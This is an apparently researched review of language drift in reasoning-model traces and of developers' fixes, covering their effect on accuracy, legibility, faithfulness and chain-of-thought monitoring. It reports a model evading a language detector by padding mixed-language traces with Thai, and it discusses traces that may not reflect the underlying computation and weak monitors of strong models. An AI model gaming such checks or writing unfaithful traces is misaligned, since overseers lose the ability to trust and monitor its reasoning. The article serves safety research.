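| English | 55.4 | 55.0 | 69.2 | 67.9 |
| Chinese | 48.5 | 49.2 | 63.6 | 64.0 |
| Portuguese | 52.6 | 46.0 | 66.8 | 64.5 |
| Spanish | 53.8 | 49.4 | 64.2 | 60.8 |
| French | 54.5 | 43.8 | 65.7 | 60.6 |
| Arabic | 45.1 | 31.3 | 63.3 | 54.8 |
| Vietnamese | 47.7 | 36.3 | 64.4 | 55.4 |
| Thai | 41.6 | 28.9 | 65.8 | 54.7 |
| Japanese | 51.1 | 34.4 | 66.1 | 53.9 |
| Korean | 50.2 | 24.9 | 65.2 | 52.2 |

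The fixes reduce accuracy very little in English and Chinese. With M-Thinker, 92% of the 1.5B model's Chinese responses were fully consistent, compared with 55% when only correct answers were rewarded, and accuracy was slightly higher. The reinforcement learning data included neither language, so this result shows that learning consistency in other languages did little harm to English and Chinese. It doesn't show how a reward applied directly to them would affect accuracy. DeepSeek's slight loss in programming is more direct evidence, and it also suggests that the effect is small. The original models also reasoned best in English and Chinese.

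The loss in accuracy varies a lot among other widely used languages. At 7 billion parameters, M-Thinker loses between 2 and 5 points in Portuguese, Spanish and French, but 12 points in Japanese and 13 in Korean. The amount of text available in a language can't be the whole explanation, since the loss is slightly larger in Japanese than in Thai. Similarity to a language the model already reasons well in may help. Zhang and colleagues found that training only on French improved results in English, Spanish and Portuguese more than training only on Japanese did.

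The smaller model usually loses more accuracy. In Korean, its accuracy falls by half, from 50.2% to 24.9%, while the 7B model's falls by about a fifth. This trend is encouraging for developers of larger models, but results from two small models aren't enough to establish how far it continues.

The fixes probably reduce accuracy most in languages with little training data. M-Thinker loses 11 to 13 points in Thai, and Park and colleagues report a loss of several points in Ukrainian with a much simpler reward. For languages such as Swahili and Telugu, the evidence comes mainly from prompting. When asked to reason in Swahili about Swahili questions, R1-Distill 32B still wrote its traces in English 75% of the time. Wang and colleagues found very low accuracy when they forced models to write in Devanagari, although the mask they used also disrupted the models.

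The accuracy loss depends more on how well a model knows the target language than on how widely people use that language. Park and colleagues also trained HyperCLOVA-X, a 1.5-billion-parameter model built around Korean by the South Korean company Naver. It kept 98.2% of its words in Korean on the arithmetic test without a language reward, and scored 63.2% in Korean against 68.0% in English. The Qwen model of the same size scored 42.2% in Korean and 74.1% in English. Reasoning in Korean therefore lowers HyperCLOVA-X's score by only 4.8 points, though the gap is small partly because its English is weaker than Qwen's.

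## Do the fixes make reasoning understandable, or only fluent?

People can rely on a trace to understand how a model reasons only if it is in one language, legible enough to follow, and faithful to the computation behind the answer. A program can check the language. To check legibility, a human or model has to try to follow the argument or use it. To check faithfulness, researchers usually have to intervene, for instance by altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

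Neither of DeepSeek's fixes measures legibility or faithfulness, so any gain in legibility or faithfulness is a side effect. Emmons and colleagues do score traces for legibility and coverage, and they intend the scores to give early warning that traces are becoming harder to monitor.

### Passing a language check in three languages

A model can fail even the language test while an automated check marks it as passing. Wang and colleagues found this when they compared their reward with the gradually rising pass mark to two rewards that score the language of a whole response at once. One was a small bonus like Mistral's. The other was their reproduction of M-Thinker, which combines a strict language check with extra credit for agreement with an English solution, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

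The M-Thinker reproduction often produced traces full of English and Chinese, with enough words in the target language to pass the detector. In one example, the task, written in Thai, is to find the probability that the reciprocal of a random odd positive integer below 2010 has a terminating decimal, then add the numerator and denominator of that probability. Only powers of 5 qualify, and five of the 1,005 odd integers are powers of 5 (1, 5, 25, 125 and 625), so the probability is 5/1005, or 1/201, and the answer is 202.

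The model got this right, but one line of its trace reads "เงื่อนไข: n' 必须 factors into 2^a * 5^b". It starts with the Thai word for "condition", continues with the Chinese for "must" and ends in English. Much of the trace mixes languages like this, but the detection program, langdetect, classified the response as Thai with a probability above 0.999999. Thai has its own script, so a moderate amount of Thai text was probably enough to produce that result.

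The argument is sound, and a reader who knows all three languages could follow it, but one who knows only Thai could not. The example therefore shows undetected language mixing, not nonsense.

Wang and colleagues think the two parts of the reward conflicted. The model could most easily earn the credit for matching the English solution by using reasoning patterns it already had in English and Chinese, and it could pass the language check by adding a little Thai. The same kind of check was "largely effective" for the model trained with the small bonus, which got no credit for matching the English solution. A coarse detector therefore produces this behaviour only when something else in the reward makes the other languages worth using.

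The evidence comes from a reproduction of M-Thinker, a competing method, so the original may behave better. Its published consistency scores of over 99% don't show whether it does, because Zhang and colleagues, who developed it, measured consistency with the same test they used in the reward. A trace that passes in training for the wrong reason will also pass in the evaluation.

Wang and colleagues propose a reward that scores each line separately, so Thai words in one line can't make up for a Chinese line elsewhere. For each of the three rewards, the next table shows the percentage of 8-billion-parameter models' responses to mathematics problems that were both correct and consistent, as the evaluation becomes stricter.

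| Reward | At least 80% of lines in the target language | At least 95% of lines |
|---|---|---|
| Small bonus for the whole response | 31.6 | 27.2 |
| M-Thinker (reproduction) | 38.2 | 22.9 |
| Line-by-line reward with rising pass mark | 37.9 | 34.3 |

M-Thinker is level with the line-by-line reward under lenient scoring, but loses 15 points and comes last under strict scoring, as expected if its traces contained scattered lines in other languages.

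Scoring by line creates its own loophole, because a model could pack its English reasoning into one very long line. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found that their model did write longer lines. In French, the longest line of a response averaged 223 tokens, compared with at most 184 for the other trained models. But langdetect assigned at least 96.7% of these longest lines to the target language, and a separate check with DeepSeek-V3 found mixing in no more than 1.6% of them. The second check is more convincing, since langdetect misjudged the Thai trace.

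### Is R1's reasoning legible?

R1 was trained with both fixes, so it is the obvious model for testing whether they make reasoning legible. The first large study seemed to show that the fixes had failed.

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose ran 14 models on GPQA Diamond, removing the answer options to make the questions harder, and had GPT-4o score each trace for illegibility. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six versions of Anthropic's Claude. All except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible traces, then returned to clear prose for the answer. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same base as R1, almost never did. Jose concluded that reinforcement learning was the likely cause.

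R1's average score was 4.30, and a fifth of its traces scored 7 or more. Its traces usually began clearly and then got worse. The post *What counts as illegible reasoning?* reprints some of the worst passages, which contain strings that knowing more languages would not help a reader understand, such as "two chemicals to Hydrogenate24difficult87hoProblem goes".

Jose treated Qwen3 as a special case because its developers had fine-tuned it on clean traces in two stages, one of them after reinforcement learning. That can't fully explain any difference from R1, since DeepSeek also used two supervised stages with reinforcement learning in between. One distinction is that DeepSeek started the second stage from the base model again.

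Jose also tested whether the illegible text helped the model. He cut off QwQ's traces where they became illegible and made the model answer from the legible part. He reports both a 53% drop in accuracy and a 36% increase in wrong answers. These figures need not conflict, because the grader could also mark an answer as partly correct, so an answer that was no longer correct wasn't always counted as wrong.

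The experiment shows that something after the cut mattered, but not that the meaningless words did, because the trace may also contain ordinary reasoning among them. If a trace contains "43 + 29 is 72", then several meaningless words, then "72 + 86 is 158", cutting it at the meaningless words also removes the second sum.

In another experiment, Jose sampled 100 responses from QwQ to each question and compared legibility with correctness. On some questions the more legible responses were correct more often, and on others less often. The average correlation was close to zero (r = 0.061). If illegible text were a more powerful way of reasoning, the less legible responses should have been correct more often.

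#### The reruns

Because DeepSeek published R1's parameters, many companies host the model, and some configure it better than others. Another researcher reran Jose's code on R1 with a different host and got very different traces.

| Result for R1 | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
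| Partly correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from the second host scored above 5, and only three scored 5. The researcher found none of them meaningfully illegible.

The accuracy figures suggest that the first host was at fault. R1's answers were more accurate on the second host, which is evidence against the possibility that the second host damaged the model and made its reasoning plainer but weaker. The improvement was especially large on the questions where the original traces had been most garbled, with the rate of wrong answers falling from 78% to 48%. Some of that fall may be a selection effect, since the comparison selects the questions on which the first host had its worst runs. Both hosts apparently ran R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so the cause of the fault remains unclear.

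*What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes a second attempt with the original code, which also failed to reproduce the garbled text. The trace that GPT-4o rated least legible in this attempt scored 5. It is a long chemistry derivation that repeatedly backtracks with "But careful", which makes it tedious to read, but it is written in ordinary English. GPT-4o scored the same traces consistently when it graded them again, so the improvement came from the traces, not from a change in the grader.

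The post also reports problems with the grading. Different grader models gave different scores to the same traces. GPT-4o also marked traces down for confusion and for switching between languages, neither of which makes reasoning illegible. A monitor can still follow confused reasoning, and seeing the confusion may be useful to it. Most of the language switches made sense in context. R1 mixed languages on more problems than R1-Zero in one test, so a grader like this can give R1's traces low legibility scores when their only fault is language mixing.

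Jose accepted that bad hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper doesn't support some of its conclusions. He thinks the QwQ results depend less on the host, though he isn't confident. He also maintains that garbled text might still help a model more than no text, even if clear reasoning would help more, and the reruns don't rule this out.

The evidence for illegible reasoning doesn't come from one paper alone. Apollo Research and METR, two organisations that evaluate AI models, have both reported incomprehensible fragments such as "parted disclaim marinade" in the traces of OpenAI models. OpenAI does not publish those traces, which makes them hard for others to study.

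The correction removes the main evidence that R1's reasoning is often illegible, but it doesn't show that the two fixes made the reasoning legible. The reruns covered only R1. Without R1-Zero results from the same reliable host to compare against, they don't show how much of R1's legibility comes from the fixes.

### Can a weaker model use the trace?

Researchers can test whether a trace helps a reader solve the problem, instead of asking a grader for an opinion. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) use small language models as the readers in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, because a developer may want a cheap, weak model to monitor a strong one. That works only if the weak model can follow what the strong one writes.

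Researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 openly available models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. They then gave increasingly long opening parts of each trace to two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, which had to continue the trace and answer the question. To keep the comparison fair, they used only problems that all 12 models had solved.

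Their main measure, first-order transfer utility, is the weak models' average accuracy over all these positions:

`FOTU = (1/|X|) · Σ μ(x)`

Here X is the set of positions, from 2% to 100% of the trace in steps of 2, and μ(x) is the weak models' accuracy after reading the first x%. In a simplified example with only four positions, at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, a trace that sets up the problem clearly enough for a weak model to finish it from the halfway point scores (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. A trace whose key step comes only at the end scores (0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.25.

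A trace that stated the answer at the start would get a perfect score without explaining anything. To guard against this, a second measure uses the point in each trace where the weak model first gets the problem right. The score is 0 if these points all fall at the same position and 1 if they are spread evenly over the whole trace. When Roytburg and colleagues recalculated the main measure using only the text before the correct answer first appears, the ranking of the models stayed much the same, with an average correlation of 0.84.

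The table ranks the models from 1 (best) to 12. "Brevity" ranks them by the length of their traces, with the shortest first.

| Model | Accuracy | Help to weak models | Evenness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 10 | 11 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 68% | 10 | 6 | 6 |
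| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 6 | 11 | 7 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 2 | 1 |

Roytburg and colleagues emphasise that the best-performing models rank among the lowest for how much they help weak models. This is true of the two most accurate, both GPT-OSS models, but the next two, Kimi-K2-Thinking and R1, rank first and third for help. The paper reports a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and help, but the 12 pairs of ranks in its table alone give about −0.17, so the conflict between accuracy and legibility is weak at most.

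Trace length correlates more strongly with helpfulness, at 0.68. The four most helpful models also write the longest traces. Longer traces can spell out steps that a strong model could have skipped. But length doesn't fully explain the ranking, which stays similar after a statistical correction for length.

R1 ranks third, which counts in favour of DeepSeek's pipeline. But R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which was trained directly on R1's selected traces, ranks tenth, and Magistral Small, from the family for which Mistral designed its language bonus, ranks last. So neither a language reward nor imitation of readable examples is enough to make a trace useful to a weaker reader. The models differ in too many other ways for the table to show what either fix contributes.

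Roytburg and colleagues then tested whether helpful traces are easier to monitor. They asked weak models to judge whether complete traces, some with wrong answers, were correct. In one version, a larger model inserted an error halfway through a sound trace and carried it through to the conclusion. In the other, the errors arose naturally, on problems that most of the 12 models had failed.

In mathematics, the more helpful a model's traces were, the more often Phi-3-Mini was right when it flagged one as wrong. The correlation was 0.90 for inserted errors and 0.87 for natural ones, falling to 0.84 and 0.48 after correction for length. On natural errors, the monitor scored 0.85 out of 1 on a combined measure of catching errors and avoiding false alarms when it read R1's traces, but 0.47 when it read those of GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model.

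On the logic puzzles with inserted errors, helpful traces led to fewer false alarms but didn't help the monitor catch more errors. On science questions, no benefit remained after correcting for length, and the relationship was negative for natural errors. The small models used as monitors probably lacked the scientific knowledge to notice false facts, even in arguments they could follow.

All of these readers were language models, so the results may not apply to people. A 1-billion-parameter model may benefit from a spelled-out calculation that a human expert would find tiresome. The three problem sets are also in English, so the study provides little evidence about legibility in the languages where a language-consistency reward has the most effect.

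### Does the answer depend on the trace?

A trace that people and models can follow may still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test this by editing the trace. If a model has written that a shirt's original price is 80 / 0.8, they might change 0.8 to 0.9 and let it continue. A model that relies on the text should then answer about 89 instead of 100. If it still answers 100, either it corrected the error or its answer did not depend on the written calculation. Researchers can also cut the trace short and check whether the model gives the same answer.

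*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods across languages to six models that DeepSeek had derived from R1 and two Qwen3 models, using questions on general knowledge and school mathematics. The models relied on their traces more in other languages than in English, and larger models relied on them less than smaller ones did.

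A plausible reason is that a model needs to work through a problem in writing when it can't solve it in a single step. A large model may know the answer to an English general-knowledge question before it writes anything, so its trace makes little difference. The same model may need the trace to answer the same question in Swahili. On this evidence, a trace can still affect the answer when it isn't in English, which is reassuring for developers who use language rewards. But the evidence is indirect because Zhao and colleagues set the language with instructions or an opening phrase and did not train the models with a reward.

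Reliance on the trace is also only part of faithfulness, because something the trace leaves out may influence the answer too. Another experiment in the same study suggests that this happens. Zhao and colleagues took a trace that a model had written for a question in one language, attached it to the same question in another language, and had the model answer immediately. In one version, they first translated all the traces into English, so that the traces differed only in the quality of their reasoning.

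The usefulness of the traces varied considerably with the language the model had originally reasoned in. Accuracy also depended on the language of the question, even when the trace was identical. The model must therefore be using information that the trace doesn't show, from either the question or its knowledge in that language.

Readers who understand every sentence of a trace may also misjudge which ones matter. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured a reasoning step's importance by how much including it changed the model's expected reward, estimated by sampling. They found that the text of a step only partly indicates its importance.

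Wang and colleagues took a model that had learned to reason in a new language and measured, layer by layer, how closely its internal representations matched those for English. In the middle layers, the match was about as close as in a model that they had trained only on correct answers and that mostly wrote in English. In the last layers, the match was weaker than in any of the comparison models. They conclude that the model keeps its English-style reasoning and expresses it in the target language in the last layers.

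A trace in fluent Thai is not evidence that the model computed in Thai throughout. The trace may still be faithful, because a good translation can convey a thought accurately, and the middle layers may represent meaning in a form that has little to do with any particular language.

### Should training reward traces at all?

A reward that depends on the trace can change what the model writes, and some researchers think developers should avoid such rewards. They are concerned that optimising a trace for its appearance may separate it from the reasoning that produces the answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that researchers at the company and elsewhere worry that the ability to monitor traces could be fragile, and it lists changes in training procedure among the threats.

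Developers need to take care to avoid grading reasoning traces, because it can happen by accident. In parts of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, the language models that helped set the reward accidentally graded traces as well. OpenAI examined the consequences and presented evidence that the mistake had not damaged monitorability. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. This case suggests that limited exposure to grading doesn't necessarily ruin traces, though it can't show that grading them is safe in general.

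The language-consistency reward is a different kind of grader because it doesn't depend on a trace's content. If a model copies from an answer key, an English trace that mentions the copying gets the same language reward as one that doesn't, so the reward doesn't push the model toward either. This limits the harm the reward can do.

That defence is strong for a reward based purely on word count, but the reward can still encourage padding in the target language. It can also push a model into a language in which it expresses itself less precisely. The trace then becomes a poorer record of the reasoning, even though the reward does not favour leaving anything out.

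The defence also doesn't cover rewards that developers combine with the word count. M-Thinker's comparison with an English solution does depend on content, and Wang and colleagues saw the model evade its language check in that setting. The simple bonus, which doesn't depend on content, caused far less trouble. This fits the view that a language reward is among the milder ways of shaping a trace, though a single reproduction can't establish it.

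Rewarding legibility directly would require a score that measures it, and the usual scores don't. Roytburg and colleagues tested two general reward models, which predict what answers people prefer, and a third that grades individual steps in mathematics. Among problems that every model had solved, the reward models' scores had almost no correlation with how much a trace helped a weaker model. The researchers suggest rewarding that help directly, by having a weak model try to finish the strong model's work. Such a reward would depend on content much more than a word count does, so the concern about optimising appearances would apply more strongly.

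Developers can also measure monitorability without rewarding it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating, during training and again before deployment, how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A developer who adds a language reward could use such evaluations to check whether the traces have become less informative.

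#### Traces that another model rewrote

Cold-start data avoids rewards but raises the same problem. DeepSeek had another model rewrite R1-Zero's traces before using them as examples, so the new model learned from polished accounts of reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning makes every word of an example more likely, so it puts more pressure per word on the content of a trace than a language-consistency reward does.

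The rewritten examples may not accurately record R1-Zero's reasoning, but faithfulness depends on how the new model uses the text it writes itself. A model can learn an argument from cleaned-up reasoning it didn't produce and then depend on each step, or it can learn to write "let me check this" out of habit, with no effect on the answer.

The reinforcement learning that follows may strengthen the useful steps, but it also reinforces harmless phrases that happen to accompany a correct solution. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* likewise says that no one knows whether DeepSeek's training, meant to make R1 more readable than R1-Zero, produces reasoning that is faithful to the model's real thought process.

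To help determine whether rewriting makes reasoning understandable or only fluent, researchers could compare a model trained on R1-Zero's raw traces with one trained on the rewritten versions. They could give both models' traces to weak readers to see which are more usable, and insert errors into the traces to see which model's answers depend more on what it has written.

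## How did Kimi, Qwen and other developers handle the tradeoff?

Developers can counter trace drift by changing the examples a model imitates, the reward, or both. Alibaba filtered mixed-language traces out of Qwen3's cold-start data and reports no language reward. Mistral, NVIDIA and Xiaomi changed the reward, but Xiaomi found that its penalty for mixing languages didn't solve the problem. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, describes verified example traces and rewards for correctness and length, but nothing aimed at language. Companies can use methods without publishing them, so an omission from a report is weak evidence that a method wasn't used.

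### Qwen3's filtered examples

Alibaba used an earlier reasoning model, QwQ-32B, to write Qwen3's example traces. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes QwQ-32B as trained directly for reasoning with reinforcement learning, and notes that Alibaba reported benchmark results comparable to DeepSeek-R1's. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B switched languages on more than a quarter of Chinese mathematics problems, so its raw output was not a reliable example of consistent language use.

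The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) sets out four training stages for the largest models:

1. Cold start. Alibaba fine-tunes the base model on selected long traces.
2. Reasoning reinforcement learning. The model trains with GRPO on 3,995 questions whose answers a program can check.
3. Thinking mode fusion. More supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to answer either with or without a trace.
4. General reinforcement learning. Training covers more than 20 kinds of task, including following instructions and using tools.

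For the cold start, Alibaba first filtered the questions. An older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, removed those whose answers were hard to verify and those it could answer correctly without a trace. QwQ-32B then wrote several responses to each remaining question, and human annotators assessed the responses where it kept failing. Finally, Alibaba discarded responses that:

- gave a wrong final answer;
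- repeated themselves substantially;
- clearly guessed without adequate reasoning;
- contradicted themselves between the trace and the summary;
- mixed languages inappropriately or shifted in style;
- looked too similar to questions set aside for validation.

These filters cover more than language. Removing lucky guesses should improve legibility, because a guess gives the reader no argument to follow. Comparing the trace with the summary comes closest to checking faithfulness, because it can catch a summary that presents a different solution. But it compares only those two texts, so a response would pass if the model copied from an answer key and neither text mentioned it.

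The word "inappropriately" would allow foreign names and technical terms. Alibaba doesn't explain what it counted as inappropriate, or whether people, a program or another model decided.

#### A small cold start and a short reinforcement run

Alibaba trained on only a selected subset of the filtered traces. It recommends keeping the number of examples and training steps low at this stage. The aim is to teach basic reasoning patterns without much emphasis on immediate performance, so that the model has more room to improve during reinforcement learning.

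In the next stage, the AIME 2024 score of the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, rose from 70.1% to 85.1% in 170 steps, so a model can still improve a great deal after a cold start on filtered traces. Alibaba reports no matching run with unfiltered traces, which would be needed to measure how much accuracy, if any, was lost by filtering.

Alibaba's short run may also have limited how far its model's reasoning traces drifted. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, which gave any link between language mixing and correctness far longer to build up. The step counts aren't directly comparable, though, because Alibaba used large batches, many responses per question, and responses from slightly older versions of the model, so each of its steps may have changed the model more.

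Alibaba also kept the model's entropy, a measure of how random its word choices are, steady or slowly rising so that training remained stable and the model kept exploring. This could make traces less readable. In SPAR's experiments, several set-ups with more random sampling produced nonsensical tokens, and Park and colleagues kept far more of their traces in Ukrainian by making sampling less random.

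#### The later stages

In stage 3, Alibaba samples the stage 2 model's responses to the stage 1 questions and keeps a selection as new example traces, to protect the accuracy gained from reinforcement learning. In describing this stage, Alibaba doesn't mention filtering out language mixing again. Stage 3 may therefore remove mixing that developed during reinforcement learning, or it may teach the model to continue it. Arun Jose attributes Qwen3's legible traces to Alibaba fine-tuning it on clean traces twice. His explanation depends on Alibaba having selected the stage 3 traces for clean text as well as correct answers.

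Stage 4 uses three kinds of reward. Fixed rules check requirements such as format, one model compares responses with reference answers, and another predicts which responses people would prefer. Alibaba doesn't mention a reward for the language of the trace. The preference model might discourage language mixing indirectly, but only if the text it scores contains mixing, and Alibaba doesn't say whether that text includes the traces.

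Alibaba used its larger models to train the smaller ones, Qwen3-30B-A3B and those with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The smaller models first imitated the larger models' responses. They then generated their own, and training moved the probabilities they assigned to each token towards those of a larger model. Alibaba reports that this took a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage process and gave better results.

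The second step has the useful side effect of discouraging language switches that the teacher wouldn't make. In GRPO, a switch into Chinese gets the same credit as the rest of a correct response. In this step, if the small model gives a Chinese word a 20% probability where its teacher gives it 1%, training pushes that probability down, whether or not the final answer is correct. But the small model also picks up the teacher's habits, so if the teacher answers Thai questions with English traces, the small model learns to do the same. That would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-4B, one of these smaller models, rarely reasoned in the question's language.

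*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* lists other kinds of changes for later Qwen reasoning models. Two models from July 2025 always write a trace and can handle about 262,000 tokens at once. The developers of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, Group Sequence Policy Optimization, which they say made training more stable and efficient.

### Kimi's rewards for correctness and length

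Moonshot's first account of a reasoning model, *Kimi k1.5* (Du, Gao and colleagues, 2025), came out in the same month as DeepSeek-R1. It describes a warm-up on a small set of long traces with verified reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning. The reward covers correctness and length, and the system can penalize repetition. The described method includes no reward for the trace's language.

Moonshot's verified warm-up traces serve much the same purpose as DeepSeek's cold-start data. Moonshot selected traces mainly for correct reasoning, while DeepSeek also had its traces rewritten in a conversational style. A correct trace may still mix languages, so verification alone doesn't guarantee language consistency.

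The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) compares K2 with other "non-thinking" models, which answer without first writing a long trace, so trace drift is less of an issue. Moonshot later released a reasoning version, K2 Thinking. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), K2, K2 Thinking and specialised in-house models wrote the candidate responses for K2.5's supervised fine-tuning. Moonshot then used human annotation and several rounds of verification to help produce the final dataset, but it doesn't list language mixing among the things it checked for.

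During reinforcement learning, K2.5 earns one reward for correct results on tasks with verifiable answers and another for using fewer tokens. On general tasks, language models grade its responses for qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and an appropriate level of detail. These graders could mark down an answer that mixes languages, but Moonshot doesn't name language consistency as a criterion.

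#### Shorter traces

Moonshot reduces length with a method called Toggle, which alternates between two kinds of training. In one phase, the model can write up to the maximum length. In the other, the reward is

`r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) if accuracy(x) < λ or |y| ≤ budget(x); otherwise 0`

Here r(x, y) is the ordinary reward for response y to question x, |y| is the length of the response, and accuracy(x) is the model's average score on the question. The budget comes from the lengths of the model's correct responses at the start of training, and λ is a threshold that Moonshot chooses.

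Suppose the accuracy threshold is 0.5, the budget is 4,000 tokens, and the model gets six of eight attempts right. A correct response of 3,000 tokens earns 1, while a correct response of 6,000 tokens earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. If only three of the eight attempts are correct, accuracy is below the threshold, so the budget doesn't apply and both responses earn 1. The model learns to be brief only on questions it can usually solve.

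When Moonshot applied Toggle to K2 Thinking, responses became 25% to 30% shorter on average, with far fewer repeated checks and mechanical calculations and a negligible effect on performance. This is an improvement for people who find long traces tedious, but it may not help a weak model monitor a strong one. K2 Thinking ranked first in Roytburg and colleagues' test of how much a trace helps weaker models, and longer traces generally helped more. Moonshot's test measured accuracy and length, so it doesn't show whether the shortened traces are as easy to follow.

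A length budget can also affect which language a model reasons in. Some of the English words that QwQ-32B-Preview inserted into its Chinese traces, such as "undefined", took fewer tokens than their Chinese equivalents. If switching languages saves tokens, a reward for brevity favours switching unless another reward opposes it. Nobody has shown that this happened in a Kimi model, but developers who reward short traces have another reason to monitor their language.

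K2.5's training formula would make a language reward easier to control if Moonshot added one. It subtracts the group's mean reward, as GRPO does, but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the earlier example of four wrong answers with traces that were 90%, 95%, 100% and 100% English, GRPO produced advantages between −1.51 and 0.90. Under K2.5's formula they would be about −0.06, −0.01, 0.04 and 0.04. Small differences in language would produce small advantages, and lowering the reward's weight would shrink them further.

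Control over length remains part of Moonshot's approach in *Kimi K3* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning at several levels of reasoning effort.

### Magistral's translated questions

Mistral made reasoning in the user's language a core design principle. In early experiments without a language constraint, its models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in the same response. *Magistral* describes these responses as coherent but undesirable for users, so the mixing did not make them illegible.

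Mistral gave a bonus of 0.1 when the question, trace and answer were in the same language, and translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian. If all the questions had been in English, a model that always reasoned in English would have earned the full bonus, and training couldn't have taught it to follow the user's language. Each of the six languages made up less than 2% of the problems if Mistral divided the translations evenly, but Mistral observed that the model could write traces in other languages too.

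The prompt also told the model to write its trace and summary in the language of the task. If the model follows this instruction at least some of the time, the bonus can reinforce that behavior.

The instruction may also help explain why a bonus of 0.1 was enough for Mistral. When Zhang and colleagues used a similar bonus on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, none of its responses in five languages were consistent. Mistral started from a much stronger model, Mistral Medium 3, that had already learned to follow instructions. Mistral also translated its questions into widely used languages and used a more lenient consistency test than Zhang and colleagues did.

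#### Scores by language

Mistral tested Magistral Medium on AIME 2024 in English and in translation. The model wrote both the trace and the answer in the language of the question.

| Language | Accuracy | Difference from English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73.6% | |
| Spanish | 69.3% | −4.3 |
| French | 68.5% | −5.1 |
| German | 66.8% | −6.8 |
| Italian | 66.7% | −6.9 |
| Russian | 65.0% | −8.6 |
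| Chinese | 63.7% | −9.9 |

The test has 30 problems, so the losses amount to between one and three problems. Mistral suggests that the constraint on the reasoning language may have caused them. It also notes that the starting model, which hadn't gone through this training, had a roughly equal drop in score on the translated problems. This points to the losses being partly due to weaker mathematical ability in those languages or flaws in the translations. To isolate the effect of the language bonus, Mistral would have to train the same model without it. Mistral states that performance on reasoning tasks held up, but its published ablations, experiments that change one part of the training at a time, cover other choices such as batch size and how advantages are normalized.

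The Qwen3 report allows a rough comparison because it gives scores on AIME 2024 and on a version of the same test in 55 languages. The multilingual scores count correct answers and don't show which language the models reasoned in.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Average over 55 languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 85.7% | 80.8% | −4.9 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 79.6% | 73.9% | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 73.5% | −6.3 |
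| Qwen3-32B | 81.4% | 75.0% | −6.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 79.5% | 68.0% | −11.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 29.3% | −40.7 |

Magistral loses an average of 6.9 points over its six translated versions, similar to the losses of R1 and Qwen3-32B. A model with no reported language reward can therefore show a gap of this size. But the 55 languages include Somali, Welsh and Telugu, while Magistral's six are all widely used and were in its training data. The Qwen models might have lost less on equally easy languages, so constraining Magistral's traces could still have lowered its scores.

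The last row concerns cold-start data. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Llama-70B by fine-tuning a Llama model on selected traces from R1. In English it came within 10 points of R1, but in translation it fell 44 points behind. Imitating orderly traces evidently didn't give it R1's ability to handle questions in many languages. The Llama model may be partly responsible, but the result suggests that English scores alone aren't enough to judge a set of training examples.

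### Penalties for mixing

*MiMo* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on the base version of Xiaomi's 7-billion-parameter model produced language mixing, as it had for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Xiaomi added a penalty for mixing to the reward but found it hard to design, because formulas and code make English words in a Chinese response harder to judge than Chinese characters in an English one.

Xiaomi reports that the penalty didn't fully remove the mixing and created a risk that the model would always respond in English, whatever the language of the question. Suppose, for example, that the penalty is 0.2 and the program wrongly flags a quarter of the Chinese traces that contain no real mixing. Those traces then lose 0.05 points on average, while traces entirely in English lose nothing. If both kinds of trace are correct equally often, training favours English even for Chinese questions.

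If a program checks only for language mixing within a response, an English trace for a Chinese question can pass. Mistral's bonus prevents this by comparing the response's main language with the question's. This check is also easier to design because it only requires the two main languages to match.

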